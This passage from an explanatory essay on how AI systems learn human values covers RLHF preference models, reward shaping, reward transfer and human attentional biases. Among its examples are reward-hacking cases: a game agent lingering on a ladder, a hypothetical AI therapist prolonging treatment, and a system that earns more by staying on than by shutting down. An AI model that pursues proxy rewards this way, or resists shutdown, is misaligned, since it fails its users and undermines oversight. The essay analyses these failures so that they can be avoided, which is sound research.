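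One could call this a leftover way of describing food. The philosophical argument is that her history explains the division well, her current rewards did not produce it and cannot be used to predict it, and it still shapes what she does. On that view she is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either her categories or her explicit values.

Psychologists have found that people divide up the world in ways their present goals don't explain. In one experiment, people watched films and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. It would be odd to call that difference a value, so a category can't be a value just because it is independent of present goals. The argument is more convincing for the dinner, where the category came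 from something the woman used to care about.

A learner needs the categories a person uses to sort her options, whether or not those categories count as values. If she is choosing between meat and dairy but the learner represents her options as spicy and mild, it will infer a preference about spiciness from a choice that wasn't based on it.

### When people rate an AI system's behaviour

Many AI systems learn from people's preferences between two examples of behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method usually assumes that people prefer the example with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with the assumption that people prefer the example with less regret. Regret measures how far the moves in an example fall short of the best available, and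 is calculated as the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over those moves.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point per move until it reaches its destination. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. The points in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. With the noise parameter at 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

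Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a game like this, in which reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models assigned a typical probability of 54% and 57% to the answers people chose, compared with 50% for guessing. The regret model did better, but neither model came close to explaining all the preferences.

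It would be easy to read this as evidence that people judge decisions and not outcomes. But nothing in the game was left to chance, and in that case a clip's regret is

V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)].

A person who cared only about outcomes, and who noticed how promising the van's position was at the end, would give the same answers. The experiment does show that people consider more than the rewards inside the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, preferences still depended on how the van's prospects had changed. The participants had learned the rewards from the experimenters, so the results concern how people use a criterion they have been given, rather than which criteria they would use on their own.

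People's expectations about what happens after a clip depend on who they think is driving. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. The analysis also included only answers that people felt extremely confident about. Still, the result suggests that people considered what this particular car would do next, whereas the regret model assumes that the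 best possible driver takes over.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tried to change how people judge clips without changing the rewards. They showed groups of about 40 people either each clip's summed reward or its regret, and people's preferences moved towards the figure they saw. Training groups of ten to calculate one of the two figures also moved their preferences towards that figure. In a follow-up experiment, new participants had the same training and then judged clips from a different game. The training in summed reward still affected their answers but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to work out.

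The wording of the question also had some effect. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which they preferred, moved their answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret.

The same researchers also ran a version that could separate judging decisions from judging outcomes. It added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a sensible decision to enter one could end badly, with the van next to a sheep. Neither of the reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. The one meant to draw attention to where the van ended up instead moved answers significantly towards regret, which excludes luck. Each group had only ten people, so this result is little more than a reason to run a larger experiment.

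### What a learner can assume

A learner should allow for both state criteria and action criteria, because the evidence for each is too strong to rule either out in advance. It shouldn't treat reluctance to perform an act as proof of an action criterion, because a remembered punishment or a train of thought cut short can produce the same reluctance. The best evidence comes from cases where the person knows the act won't have its usual consequences. Even then, the reluctance may come from a stored forecast of those consequences, so the learner would need to see whether it fades as the person repeats the act without harm.

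A value learner also should not count every repetition of a choice as new evidence. A choice is more informative when circumstances have just changed and the person has noticed. But the first few choices in an unfamiliar setting are not ideal evidence, because people may still be finding out what they like. The most useful period probably comes after that and before the choice becomes routine, and its length will differ from person to person.

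A learner trained on people's ratings of clips can reasonably assume that the raters consider where the behaviour is heading. It also needs a record of the question they answered and what they believed about the system, because a change in the question or in those beliefs can change a person's answers even when their values stay the same.

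## What goes wrong when a learner mistakes one kind of score for another?

People who rate clips of a system's behaviour seem to consider where the behaviour is heading, but most learners are designed as if raters only add up the rewards inside each clip. Such a learner can mistake a judgement about everything that follows the clip for a reward. The harm depends on which score the learner has inferred and where it uses that score. Using an advantage as a reward can be harmless, but using a long-run value as one can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

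### An advantage used as a reward

Suppose the delivery van, which loses one point per move, is three moves from its destination, so V is −3. Driving towards the destination has a Q of −3 and therefore an advantage of 0. Driving away takes one move and leaves the van four moves from its destination, so it has a Q of −5 and an advantage of −2. A learner that mistakes these advantages for rewards will conclude that the van loses nothing when it moves towards the destination and loses two points when it moves away. These rewards are wrong, but a van that maximises them still drives straight to its destination.

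Knox and colleagues proved that exact advantages preserve the best behaviour in every environment. No action has an advantage above 0, so if advantages are the rewards, no course of action can earn more than 0 in total. Taking the best action every time earns exactly 0. Every state therefore has a long-run value of 0 under the mistaken rewards, and the Q of an action is just its advantage:

Q_new(s,a) = A(s,a) + 0.

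The actions with an advantage of 0 are the best actions under both the mistaken rewards and the true rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) showed in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the mistaken rewards also rank all worse policies correctly from any given starting state. On a trip with no randomness, each advantage equals the true reward plus the change in V. When we add up the advantages, the V terms along the way cancel, leaving the true total minus V at the start. For example, a van that starts three moves away and makes one wrong turn loses 5 points in true rewards and 2 in advantages. The difference is 3 points for every route from that start.

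Mistaking advantages for rewards can speed up training. If a van learning by trial and error loses one point for every move, it finds out only later that it went the wrong way, whereas an advantage penalises the wrong turn at once. Knox and colleagues trained simulated agents in 100 grid worlds and found that the agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

### When the learned advantage is slightly wrong

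The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot guarantee this. If a learner adds 1.5 points to every move, both clips in each pair gain the same amount, so its predictions don't change. But a move towards the destination now earns 1.5 points and a move away loses only 0.5, so the van can gain a point by backing up one move and returning. Driving to the destination would earn 4.5 points and end the trip, while repeating the loop earns a point every two moves indefinitely, so the van never delivers anything.

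Exact advantages would prevent this, because the changes in V cancel around a loop and leave the true reward, which is −2 for two wasted moves. Errors in the other direction cause problems in tasks that should continue indefinitely, because if every loop loses points, the machine does best by ending the task.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared a machine that used the learned scores as rewards with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted the better machine, based on whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points. In the other two, both machines behaved almost optimally.

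The easiest remedy is to take the highest-scoring action, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. But this is appropriate only if the scores are advantages. Designers could also shift the scores in each state so that the best is 0, which removed every difference in the 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues advise against this shift because it could change the best behaviour if people had judged the clips by summed reward.

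They prefer to let clips run past the end of a task, with extra steps that earn 0 by definition. This gives the learner a fixed point for its scale. In their tests, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that learned rewards often keep an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or avoiding its end.

The distinction also applies to ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other chatbots. When their developers trained them on people's preferences, they treated each reply as a separate task and gave later turns of the conversation no weight. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. Ignoring later turns is correct if the score is an advantage, which already takes them into account.

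### The same scores in a changed environment

Advantages depend on the dynamics, so a machine that treats them as rewards may choose the wrong actions when the dynamics change. Suppose Dana walks round the lawn only to protect the grass. She crosses it when the ground is frozen, but a machine that recorded her advantages on an ordinary day and used them as rewards still walks round.

Using an advantage as a reward is an example of reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. They showed that a designer can replace a reward r with

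r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing the optimal policy. Here s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it, Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the weight on later rewards (the β in the formulas for Dana's walk). The machine gains Φ when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so it can't profit from going round in circles. If Φ is V and nothing is left to chance, the formula gives the advantage. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of change is sure to preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics are unknown.

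Shaping is useful to designers but creates a problem for value learners. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that a learner that sees only optimal behaviour cannot, in general, tell the true reward from a shaped version. They use a three-state example to show why this matters when the dynamics change.

We can picture their example as an office drinks machine. The left button gives coffee, which a man likes, and the right button gives soup, which he dislikes. After each drink he returns to the machine. If γ is 1 and Φ is 1 for holding coffee, −1 for holding soup and 0 for standing at the machine, the rewards are as follows.

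| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing left | 0 | 1 |
| Pressing right | 0 | −1 |
| Drinking coffee | 1 | 0 |
| Drinking soup | −1 | 0 |

Under either reward, a round with coffee is worth 1 and a round with soup is worth −1, so the best policy is to press left. Then an engineer accidentally swaps the two pipes. Under the true reward, the best policy is now to press right. A machine that learned the shaped reward keeps pressing left and brings the man soup every time, while its score under the shaped reward rises by 1 per round.

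### Rewards that score only states

The shaped reward in the table scores button presses, which are actions. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed that learners use only rewards that score states. They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward no matter what the dynamics are.

They published two theorems about noisily rational agents whose true reward depends only on the state. By the first, a learned reward is disentangled if it also depends only on the state and reproduces the agent's policy in a training environment where all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant. Conversely, by the second theorem, a reward that is disentangled under all possible dynamics must depend only on the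 state.

The drinks machine shows why the states have to be linked. The man alternates between standing at the machine and having a drink, so no state can lead to both. A learner could therefore give standing at the machine a reward of 10, coffee −9 and soup −11. Each round still adds up to 1 with coffee or −1 with soup, so this reward fits his behaviour. But if he could also wait at the machine, the learned reward would make waiting there forever the best policy. A learner that had seen him turn down the chance to wait could have ruled this reward out.

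The first theorem also needs an unstated condition, that each action has one certain result, because its proof fails otherwise. Suppose the motorway is jammed on one evening in ten, and a driver can't tell in advance which. She might score the trip at 2 whether or not it is jammed, or she might score a clear trip at 12 and a jam at −88. The average is 2 either way, so she prefers the motorway to a river road worth 1.5. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 11%, the average stays at 2 under the first reward but falls to 1 under the second, so under the second she should switch to the river road. Both rewards score only states, and all the states are linked, provided that she can also wait at the junction.

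Fu and colleagues tested the idea with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A neural network learns to tell an expert's moves from a machine's, while the machine learns to make moves that the network misclassifies as the expert's. Fu and colleagues split the network's output into a score for the current state and a shaping term meant to capture whatever depended on the dynamics.

In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. It also led to optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, whereas a version that could score actions did little better than acting at random. In a maze, the researchers moved the wall so that the path to the goal went round the right instead of the left. The state-only version alone consistently reached the goal. Rewards that scored actions sent the machine along its old path, which was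 now blocked.

For a harder test, they taught a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. That was less than half the 315.5 it scored when trained directly on the true reward, but a copy of the original policy scored −58.8, and an earlier method of learning rewards scored about −44. Restricting rewards to states also lowered scores when nothing changed between training and testing. On a standard simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with state-only rewards and 1,840 with rewards that could also depend on actions.

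### How far can a learned reward transfer?

Analyses since that 2017 work give a more complicated picture. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit a noisily rational agent's behaviour. If the learner has the right model of the agent and stays in the environment where it observed the agent, the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order.

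This guarantee does not hold in a new environment. Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on which state follows an action, which allows the kind of ambiguity seen on the motorway. They proved that if the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment. They also measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, the greatest possible difference. Some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ by 1 in the new environment. The same happens if only the weight on later rewards changes, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

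A tiny change in the dynamics can matter this much when the rewards are extreme. The driver could also score a clear trip at 102 and a jam at −898, which again averages 2. The chance of a jam then needs to rise only from 10% to 10.1% for the average to fall by a whole point. A learner could reasonably rule out the most extreme rewards by assuming that nobody minds traffic that much, but it would have to base that assumption on something other than the driver's choices on that road. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that observing the driver in several environments also reduces the ambiguity.

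Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about state-only rewards. They replace the requirement for linked states with a condition on the matrix P, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. With n states and I as the identity matrix, the condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1.

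Roughly, this means that the environment does not contain two separate groups of states that the agent can never leave. Zhang and colleagues proved that a matrix filled with random probabilities almost always meets the condition when there are many states. They conclude that the training algorithms are the cause when rewards transfer badly, and recommend using one algorithm to learn the reward and another to act on it.

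However, the condition cannot be sufficient, because the motorway example satisfies it and two quite different state-only rewards still fit the driver's behaviour. Random probabilities that connect every state to every other are also a poor model of most real environments, such as a road network where each junction leads to only a few others. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a limited number of obstacles.

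None of this helps if people's true criteria score actions, because the theorems about state-only rewards assume that the criteria score only states. A learner limited to ordinary states would mistake Dana's objection to treading on grass for concern about the lawn's condition, and would walk across it on a frozen morning if it expected to do no damage.

Designers could let the learner represent her objection by recording the last action in the state. But that would bring back the problem at the drinks machine, because "has just pressed the left button" would then be a state and could have a reward of 1. Limiting a learner to state criteria therefore protects it from shaped rewards only if its states leave out what the person did, and leaving that out is safe only if people don't care about it.

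### A long-run value used as a reward

A learner can confuse what people want for its own sake (a terminal goal) with what they want as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant should look for a healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables.

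An instrumental goal can have a low reward and a high long-run value. Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which confusing the two is disastrous. Suppose a robot fishes on behalf of an angler. Waiting for a bite has a reward of 0, having a fish on the line has a reward of −1 because it strains the equipment, and landing the fish has a large reward M, say 100. In each minute of waiting, the chance of a bite is ε, say 0.01. Once a fish is on the line, the robot can land it or keep holding it. After landing a fish, it goes back to waiting.

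The angler wants the robot to land every fish. On average, each fish takes 100 minutes of waiting, one minute on the line and one minute to land, so the robot earns 99 points every 102 minutes, or about 0.97 a minute. The general formula for points per minute is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 points for having a fish on the line. Under this reward, landing every fish earns 105 points per 102 minutes, or about 1.03 a minute, while holding one fish forever earns 5 a minute. The robot therefore never lands its first fish. Its true reward is −1 a minute, the lowest average any policy can produce. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for having a fish on the line would have the same effect.

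Mixing a little long-run value into the learned reward is enough to cause such an error. Since the fishing never ends, Marklund and colleagues define long-run value by how far future rewards exceed or fall short of the average reward, which is 0.97 here. By this measure, having a fish on the line is worth about 97 points more than waiting, and having just landed one about 99 more. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the long-run value, the robot stops landing fish once the weight on value exceeds about 2%. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed weight on value, however small, the robot gets the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

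A robot that mistook advantages for rewards would behave correctly here, because holding the fish for another minute has an advantage of about −1.97, while landing it has an advantage of 0. An advantage reflects changes in the robot's prospects, so the robot gets nothing extra for standing still. If it used long-run value as a reward instead, it would get more reward every minute for being close to success.

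### How ordinary training can produce this mistake

Suppose people compare two clips that start in the same state and end one step later in different states. Because the clips start alike, people who look ahead will choose according to the long-run values of the two final states. A learner that assumes people only add up the rewards in each clip will explain their choices by giving those final states different rewards.

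Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the long-run value plus a constant. In the fishing example, a robot trained this way gets the worst possible average whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but as the 2% threshold shows, a mixture can be just as bad.

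An environment is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit, and other states with high long-run value are easy to revisit but have rewards well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many such environments, although their theorem about small weights covers only the three-state example.

They find a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on learned rewards, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, whereas it can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

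Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist treats a patient who washes his hands obsessively by asking him to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If its learned reward credits each short success, it may repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. If people want a system to shut itself down, a learned reward might credit each step towards shutdown, and the system could earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. Marklund and colleagues accept that a responsible provider would notice and fix the therapist's behaviour. They worry that the therapist would then pursue another instrumental goal, and that each such goal would need its own fix.

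### Learning rewards and values separately

A learner can avoid this mistake if it accounts for people looking ahead. Marklund and Van Roy compare three models of how people score a clip.

| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of the rewards in the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Sum of the advantages of the actions in the clip (regret with the sign reversed) |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of the rewards in the clip, plus the person's own estimate of V for the state where it ends |

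With the bootstrapped model, the learner estimates a reward and a long-run value together, then gives the machine only the reward. The two are easy to separate in some comparisons. Suppose the angler sees two clips of equal length that both end with a fish just landed. In the first, the fish spends an extra minute on the line, while in the second the robot spends that minute waiting. The final state has the same value in both, so if she prefers the second clip, the learner can infer that having a fish on the line is worse in itself than waiting.

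The person's estimate of V can also be wrong without misleading the learner. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them falsely believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she valued the other corners highly. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

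Learners that assume cumulative advantage cannot handle such false beliefs. If the learner knows the walls are solid and assumes the person knows it too, it can explain her preference for moves towards a wall only by inferring that she finds something rewarding there.

Marklund and Van Roy also proved a more general result. Suppose a person's preferences over whole futures follow some reward function, and she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Then if a reward and a long-run value together explain all her choices between clips, that reward ranks futures as she does. (The proof also assumes that she expects the effects of any clip to fade in the long run.)

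The bootstrapped model still works if people only add up rewards, because the learner can set every V to 0. It fails if people judge by advantage and have false beliefs about the environment, but so do the other two models. If people choose by bootstrapped return, a learner that assumes either of the other models can infer the wrong reward.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the model only on choices they had simulated with it, so their experiments don't show that people choose this way. It may be hard to tell from real preferences whether they do, because the bootstrapped and cumulative-advantage models predict the same choice between any two clips that start in the same state when outcomes are deterministic and the person's estimates are correct.

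### The three mistakes compared

| Mistake | When it is harmless | What can go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an advantage as a reward | The advantages are exact and the environment stays the same | Small errors make the machine go round in loops or end a task too early | Taking the highest-scoring action in each state without adding up scores |
| Using the same scores in a changed environment | The change leaves the best actions as they were | The machine repeats actions that no longer lead where the person wanted | Observing the person in several environments, or scoring only states if people's criteria do so too |
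| Using a long-run value as a reward | The machine cannot gain by lingering in promising states | The machine stays close to the goal and never reaches it | Estimating reward and long-run value separately, then acting only on the reward |

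## How can a learner tell what people do not value from what they did not notice?

A driver takes the river road on an evening when the bridge is closed. A learner whose data include the closure needs to explain why it did not affect her choice. Several possible explanations fit orthonormal's warning that people's heuristics may not use all the important information.

Perhaps the closure doesn't matter to her, because she enjoys the detour over the next bridge. Perhaps she had the radio off and never heard about it. She may have heard, but been thinking about work when she reached the junction. Or she may have remembered the closure and still chosen the road that looked clearer, because it is easier to judge which road looks clearer than which would get her home sooner. Psychologists call this last explanation attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one thing instead judges a related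 thing that comes to mind more easily, usually without realising it.

She makes the same turn in each case, but a machine that knows about the bridge should respond differently.

| Why the closure made no difference | What would change her choice | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| She does not mind the detour | No news about the bridge | Leave her route alone |
| She did not know | Telling her | Tell her, or plan as she would if she knew |
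| She knew but was not thinking about it | Reminding her at the junction | Remind her when it matters, and learn what she tends to miss |
| She answered an easier question | Showing her both arrival times | Put the harder question to her, and find out which answer she stands by |

None of the experiments suggested by the middle column is conclusive. A reminder also implies that the bridge is important, so she might change her route just to be agreeable. If she drives home purely by habit, she may ignore all three prompts even though she hates the detour.

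### The closed café

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person knew it was closed, it has to find another reason for the trip, such as a fondness for walking.

Suppose the trip costs him 1 point of effort, the walk is worth w, a coffee is worth c, and he thinks the café is open with probability p. If he is rational, he goes when

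w + pc > 1.

A learner that assumes he knew the café was closed sets p to 0, and must infer that the walk alone is worth more than 1 to him. If he was sure it was open, p is 1, and the walk may be worth nothing to him. The mistake also leaves the learner with no reason to tell him the opening hours, because in its model he already knows them and came for the exercise.

Letting the learner estimate p as well does not solve the problem, because the trip depends only on the product of p and c. A man who is certain the café is open and values coffee at 2 has the same reason to go as a man who gives it even odds and values coffee at 4. The learner needs other evidence about what he believed. His behaviour at the locked door would help, because someone who came for coffee will probably look for another café, while someone who came for the walk will carry on.

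Ignorance can also hide a preference. If a woman has never heard of the café round the corner, it looks to the learner as if she doesn't want to go there, even if she would love it. The opposite error occurs when a person knows more than the learner thinks. A man who walks past the nearest café may seem irrational until the learner finds out that its coffee machine is broken.

Steinhardt and Evans also consider someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences. In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, and a learner concludes that the person wants to reset passwords. The person once knew each password, so a learner can't work out what people know by keeping a list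 of everything they have been told.

### Planning with part of the scene left out

A driver can know there is ice on the road and still plan as if there were none. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for inferring this kind of inattention from behaviour.

Their model of the driver has two stages. First, he picks a set of objects to think about, such as two parked cars and a traffic cone. Then he plans perfectly, but as if those were the only objects on the road. If he leaves out the ice, he doesn't plan for skidding.

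Three things affect which set he picks. A set is more likely if planning with it works out well on the real road, and less likely if it contains more objects, because each takes effort to keep in mind. The driver may also have a bias towards noticing or ignoring some kinds of object, whatever their importance on this trip. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may be in the habit of ignoring ice. The probability that he thinks about the set C in situation s is proportional to

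exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C)).

Here V(s, π_C) is the reward he can really expect if he follows the plan he makes with C, and |C| is the number of objects in C. H(s, C) is the sum of his biases, with λ_ice added for each visible ice patch in C, λ_cone for each cone and λ_parked for each parked car. The formula has the same form as noisily rational choice, but it describes his choice of what to think about.

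Suppose allowing for one ice patch would gain him 3 points on average. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves a net benefit of 2. He then notices the patch 88% of the time if λ_ice is 0, and 12% of the time if it is −4. But if allowing for a parked car would gain him 80 points, he will notice it almost every time, even with a bias of −50.

The learner observes the driver's moves but not what he was thinking about. For each possible set of objects, it works out how likely those moves would be if he had planned with that set, and multiplies this by the probability that he picked the set. It adds up the results over all the sets, then looks for the biases that make the total as large as possible:

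Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t).

Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with 1,000 simulated drivers, each with randomly chosen biases about ice, cones and parked cars. A driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice had no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. After watching each driver make 125 trips, the learner estimated all three biases together. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars, because drivers nearly always have good reason to notice a parked car and so this bias rarely affects what they do.

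They then checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver as one with unusual tastes. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the learner the true reward, plus the option of adding a bonus for driving on ice. The inattentive driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The best-fitting ice lover crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. (Like the cake eater's choices, his moves would still fit a reward that scored every action in every state separately.)

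The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes from recordings published by the self-driving company Waymo. The simulated drivers each paid attention to only one other vehicle, and their biases concerned how that vehicle was moving relative to their own. The learner needed about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 such drivers to recover their biases reliably.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated biases only for simulated drivers, who behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed. Real drivers also shift their attention during a trip, which the model does not allow. More important here, the learner was given the true reward and had to infer only the biases. A learner that doesn't know the reward would also have to work out whether a driver who hits a cone didn't notice it or didn't mind hitting it. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring the reward and the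 biases together to future work.

In their model, moderate inattention tends to disappear when the stakes are high. A simulated driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over one patch but avoided another, while a driver with a bias ten times as strong drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars. A learner could therefore check whether someone who ignores a feature in minor decisions takes it into account in major ones.

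### Colder for longer

People can also have the relevant information and still base their judgement on something else. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 seconds while it slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more, but 22 of the 32 students picked it when asked which trial they would rather repeat. In a replication, 24 of 37 did.

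A learner that assumed noisily rational choice, with σ = 1, would infer that the extra 30 seconds of discomfort were worth about 0.8 points to these students.

Kahneman and colleagues offer another explanation, now known as the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, people read ratings of someone's discomfort, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series has more total discomfort (19 against 15), but its peak and end average 6, compared with 8 for the first.

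Ignorance of the duration does not seem to explain the students' choices. On average they judged the longer trial to be longer, although six thought it was shorter and nine saw no difference. Their choices were strongly correlated with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80) but hardly at all with which they thought was longer (0.16). They also seem to have minded the extra pain. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, though they did not test this. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

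Kahneman and colleagues describe duration neglect as a matter of attention, so inattention and substitution are not clearly distinct. In practice, it matters whether a reminder of the durations would be enough to change people's choices. The experiment did not test this, because the students compared the durations only after choosing and nobody asked them to choose again.

Later research gives clearer support for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a strong correlation (0.58) between people's overall judgements of an experience and its peak and end. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted the judgements about as well. An average also ignores duration and, like the peak-end rule, it favours the series 2, 5, 8, 4 (average 4.75)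 over 2, 5, 8 (average 5). A learner that sees someone prefer the longer series therefore can't tell whether the person used the peak and end or the average.

In nine studies with 569 people, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024, *First impressions or good endings?*) found that preferences depended both on when rewards came and on when people had to evaluate the experience. A learner should therefore record when it asked people for a judgment, as well as what they answered.

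*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a trial that also found this effect, in which doctors prolonged some patients' colonoscopies by leaving the tip of the instrument still briefly at the end. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, and significantly more of them came back for another. They did not know why it had taken longer, and Armitage points out that the effect might disappear if they did. Telling them would help a learner find out whether they had overlooked the extra time or did not mind it. Whether a machine should honour a preference that depends on patients not knowing the reason is a separate, moral question.

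### The price of 200,000 birds

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked three groups how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl, changing only the number of birds between groups.

| Birds saved | People asked | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
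| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Offers varied widely within each group, so the $8 difference between the smallest and largest numbers of birds could easily be due to chance. But the samples were large enough that even a true doubling of the average offer is unlikely, let alone the hundredfold increase that a fixed price per bird would imply.

A popular explanation is attribute substitution, in which people who find it hard to say what 20,000 birds are worth instead picture one bird soaked in oil and say how upsetting that is. The picture is the same however many birds there are. Other explanations fit the same answers. People may have skimmed over the number, or wanted to give a reasonable sum to a good cause without caring how much it achieved. In the last case, the number of birds doesn't matter to their decision, although it may matter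 in others.

Exxon paid for the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when the company expected governments to use surveys like this to calculate what it owed. The researchers say Exxon did not influence their choice of topics or methods, and Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass the test. Economists still disagree about these surveys. Whitehead (2024) defends common survey practices against later criticism by Desvousges and two other colleagues.

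Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, argues in a foreword to its second edition that the design was demanding for participants because each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare options. He cites a study in which people who compared several levels of a benefit were more sensitive to its size than people in a parallel survey without such comparisons.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee found in the 1990s that this kind of comparison can reverse a preference. People who saw only one second-hand dictionary offered more for a small one in perfect condition than for a much larger one with a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a dictionary should have until they can compare it with another.

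A learner given only separate offers would infer that people care about covers and not about entries. Showing people both dictionaries corrects this mistake, because the comparison lets them interpret information they already had. But side-by-side judgements can also mislead. A buyer comparing two televisions in a shop may pay extra for the brighter picture, then never notice the difference at home. If a machine is choosing something that a person will use without the alternatives beside it, it needs to identify which differences will still matter then.

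### What an evaluator thinks she saw

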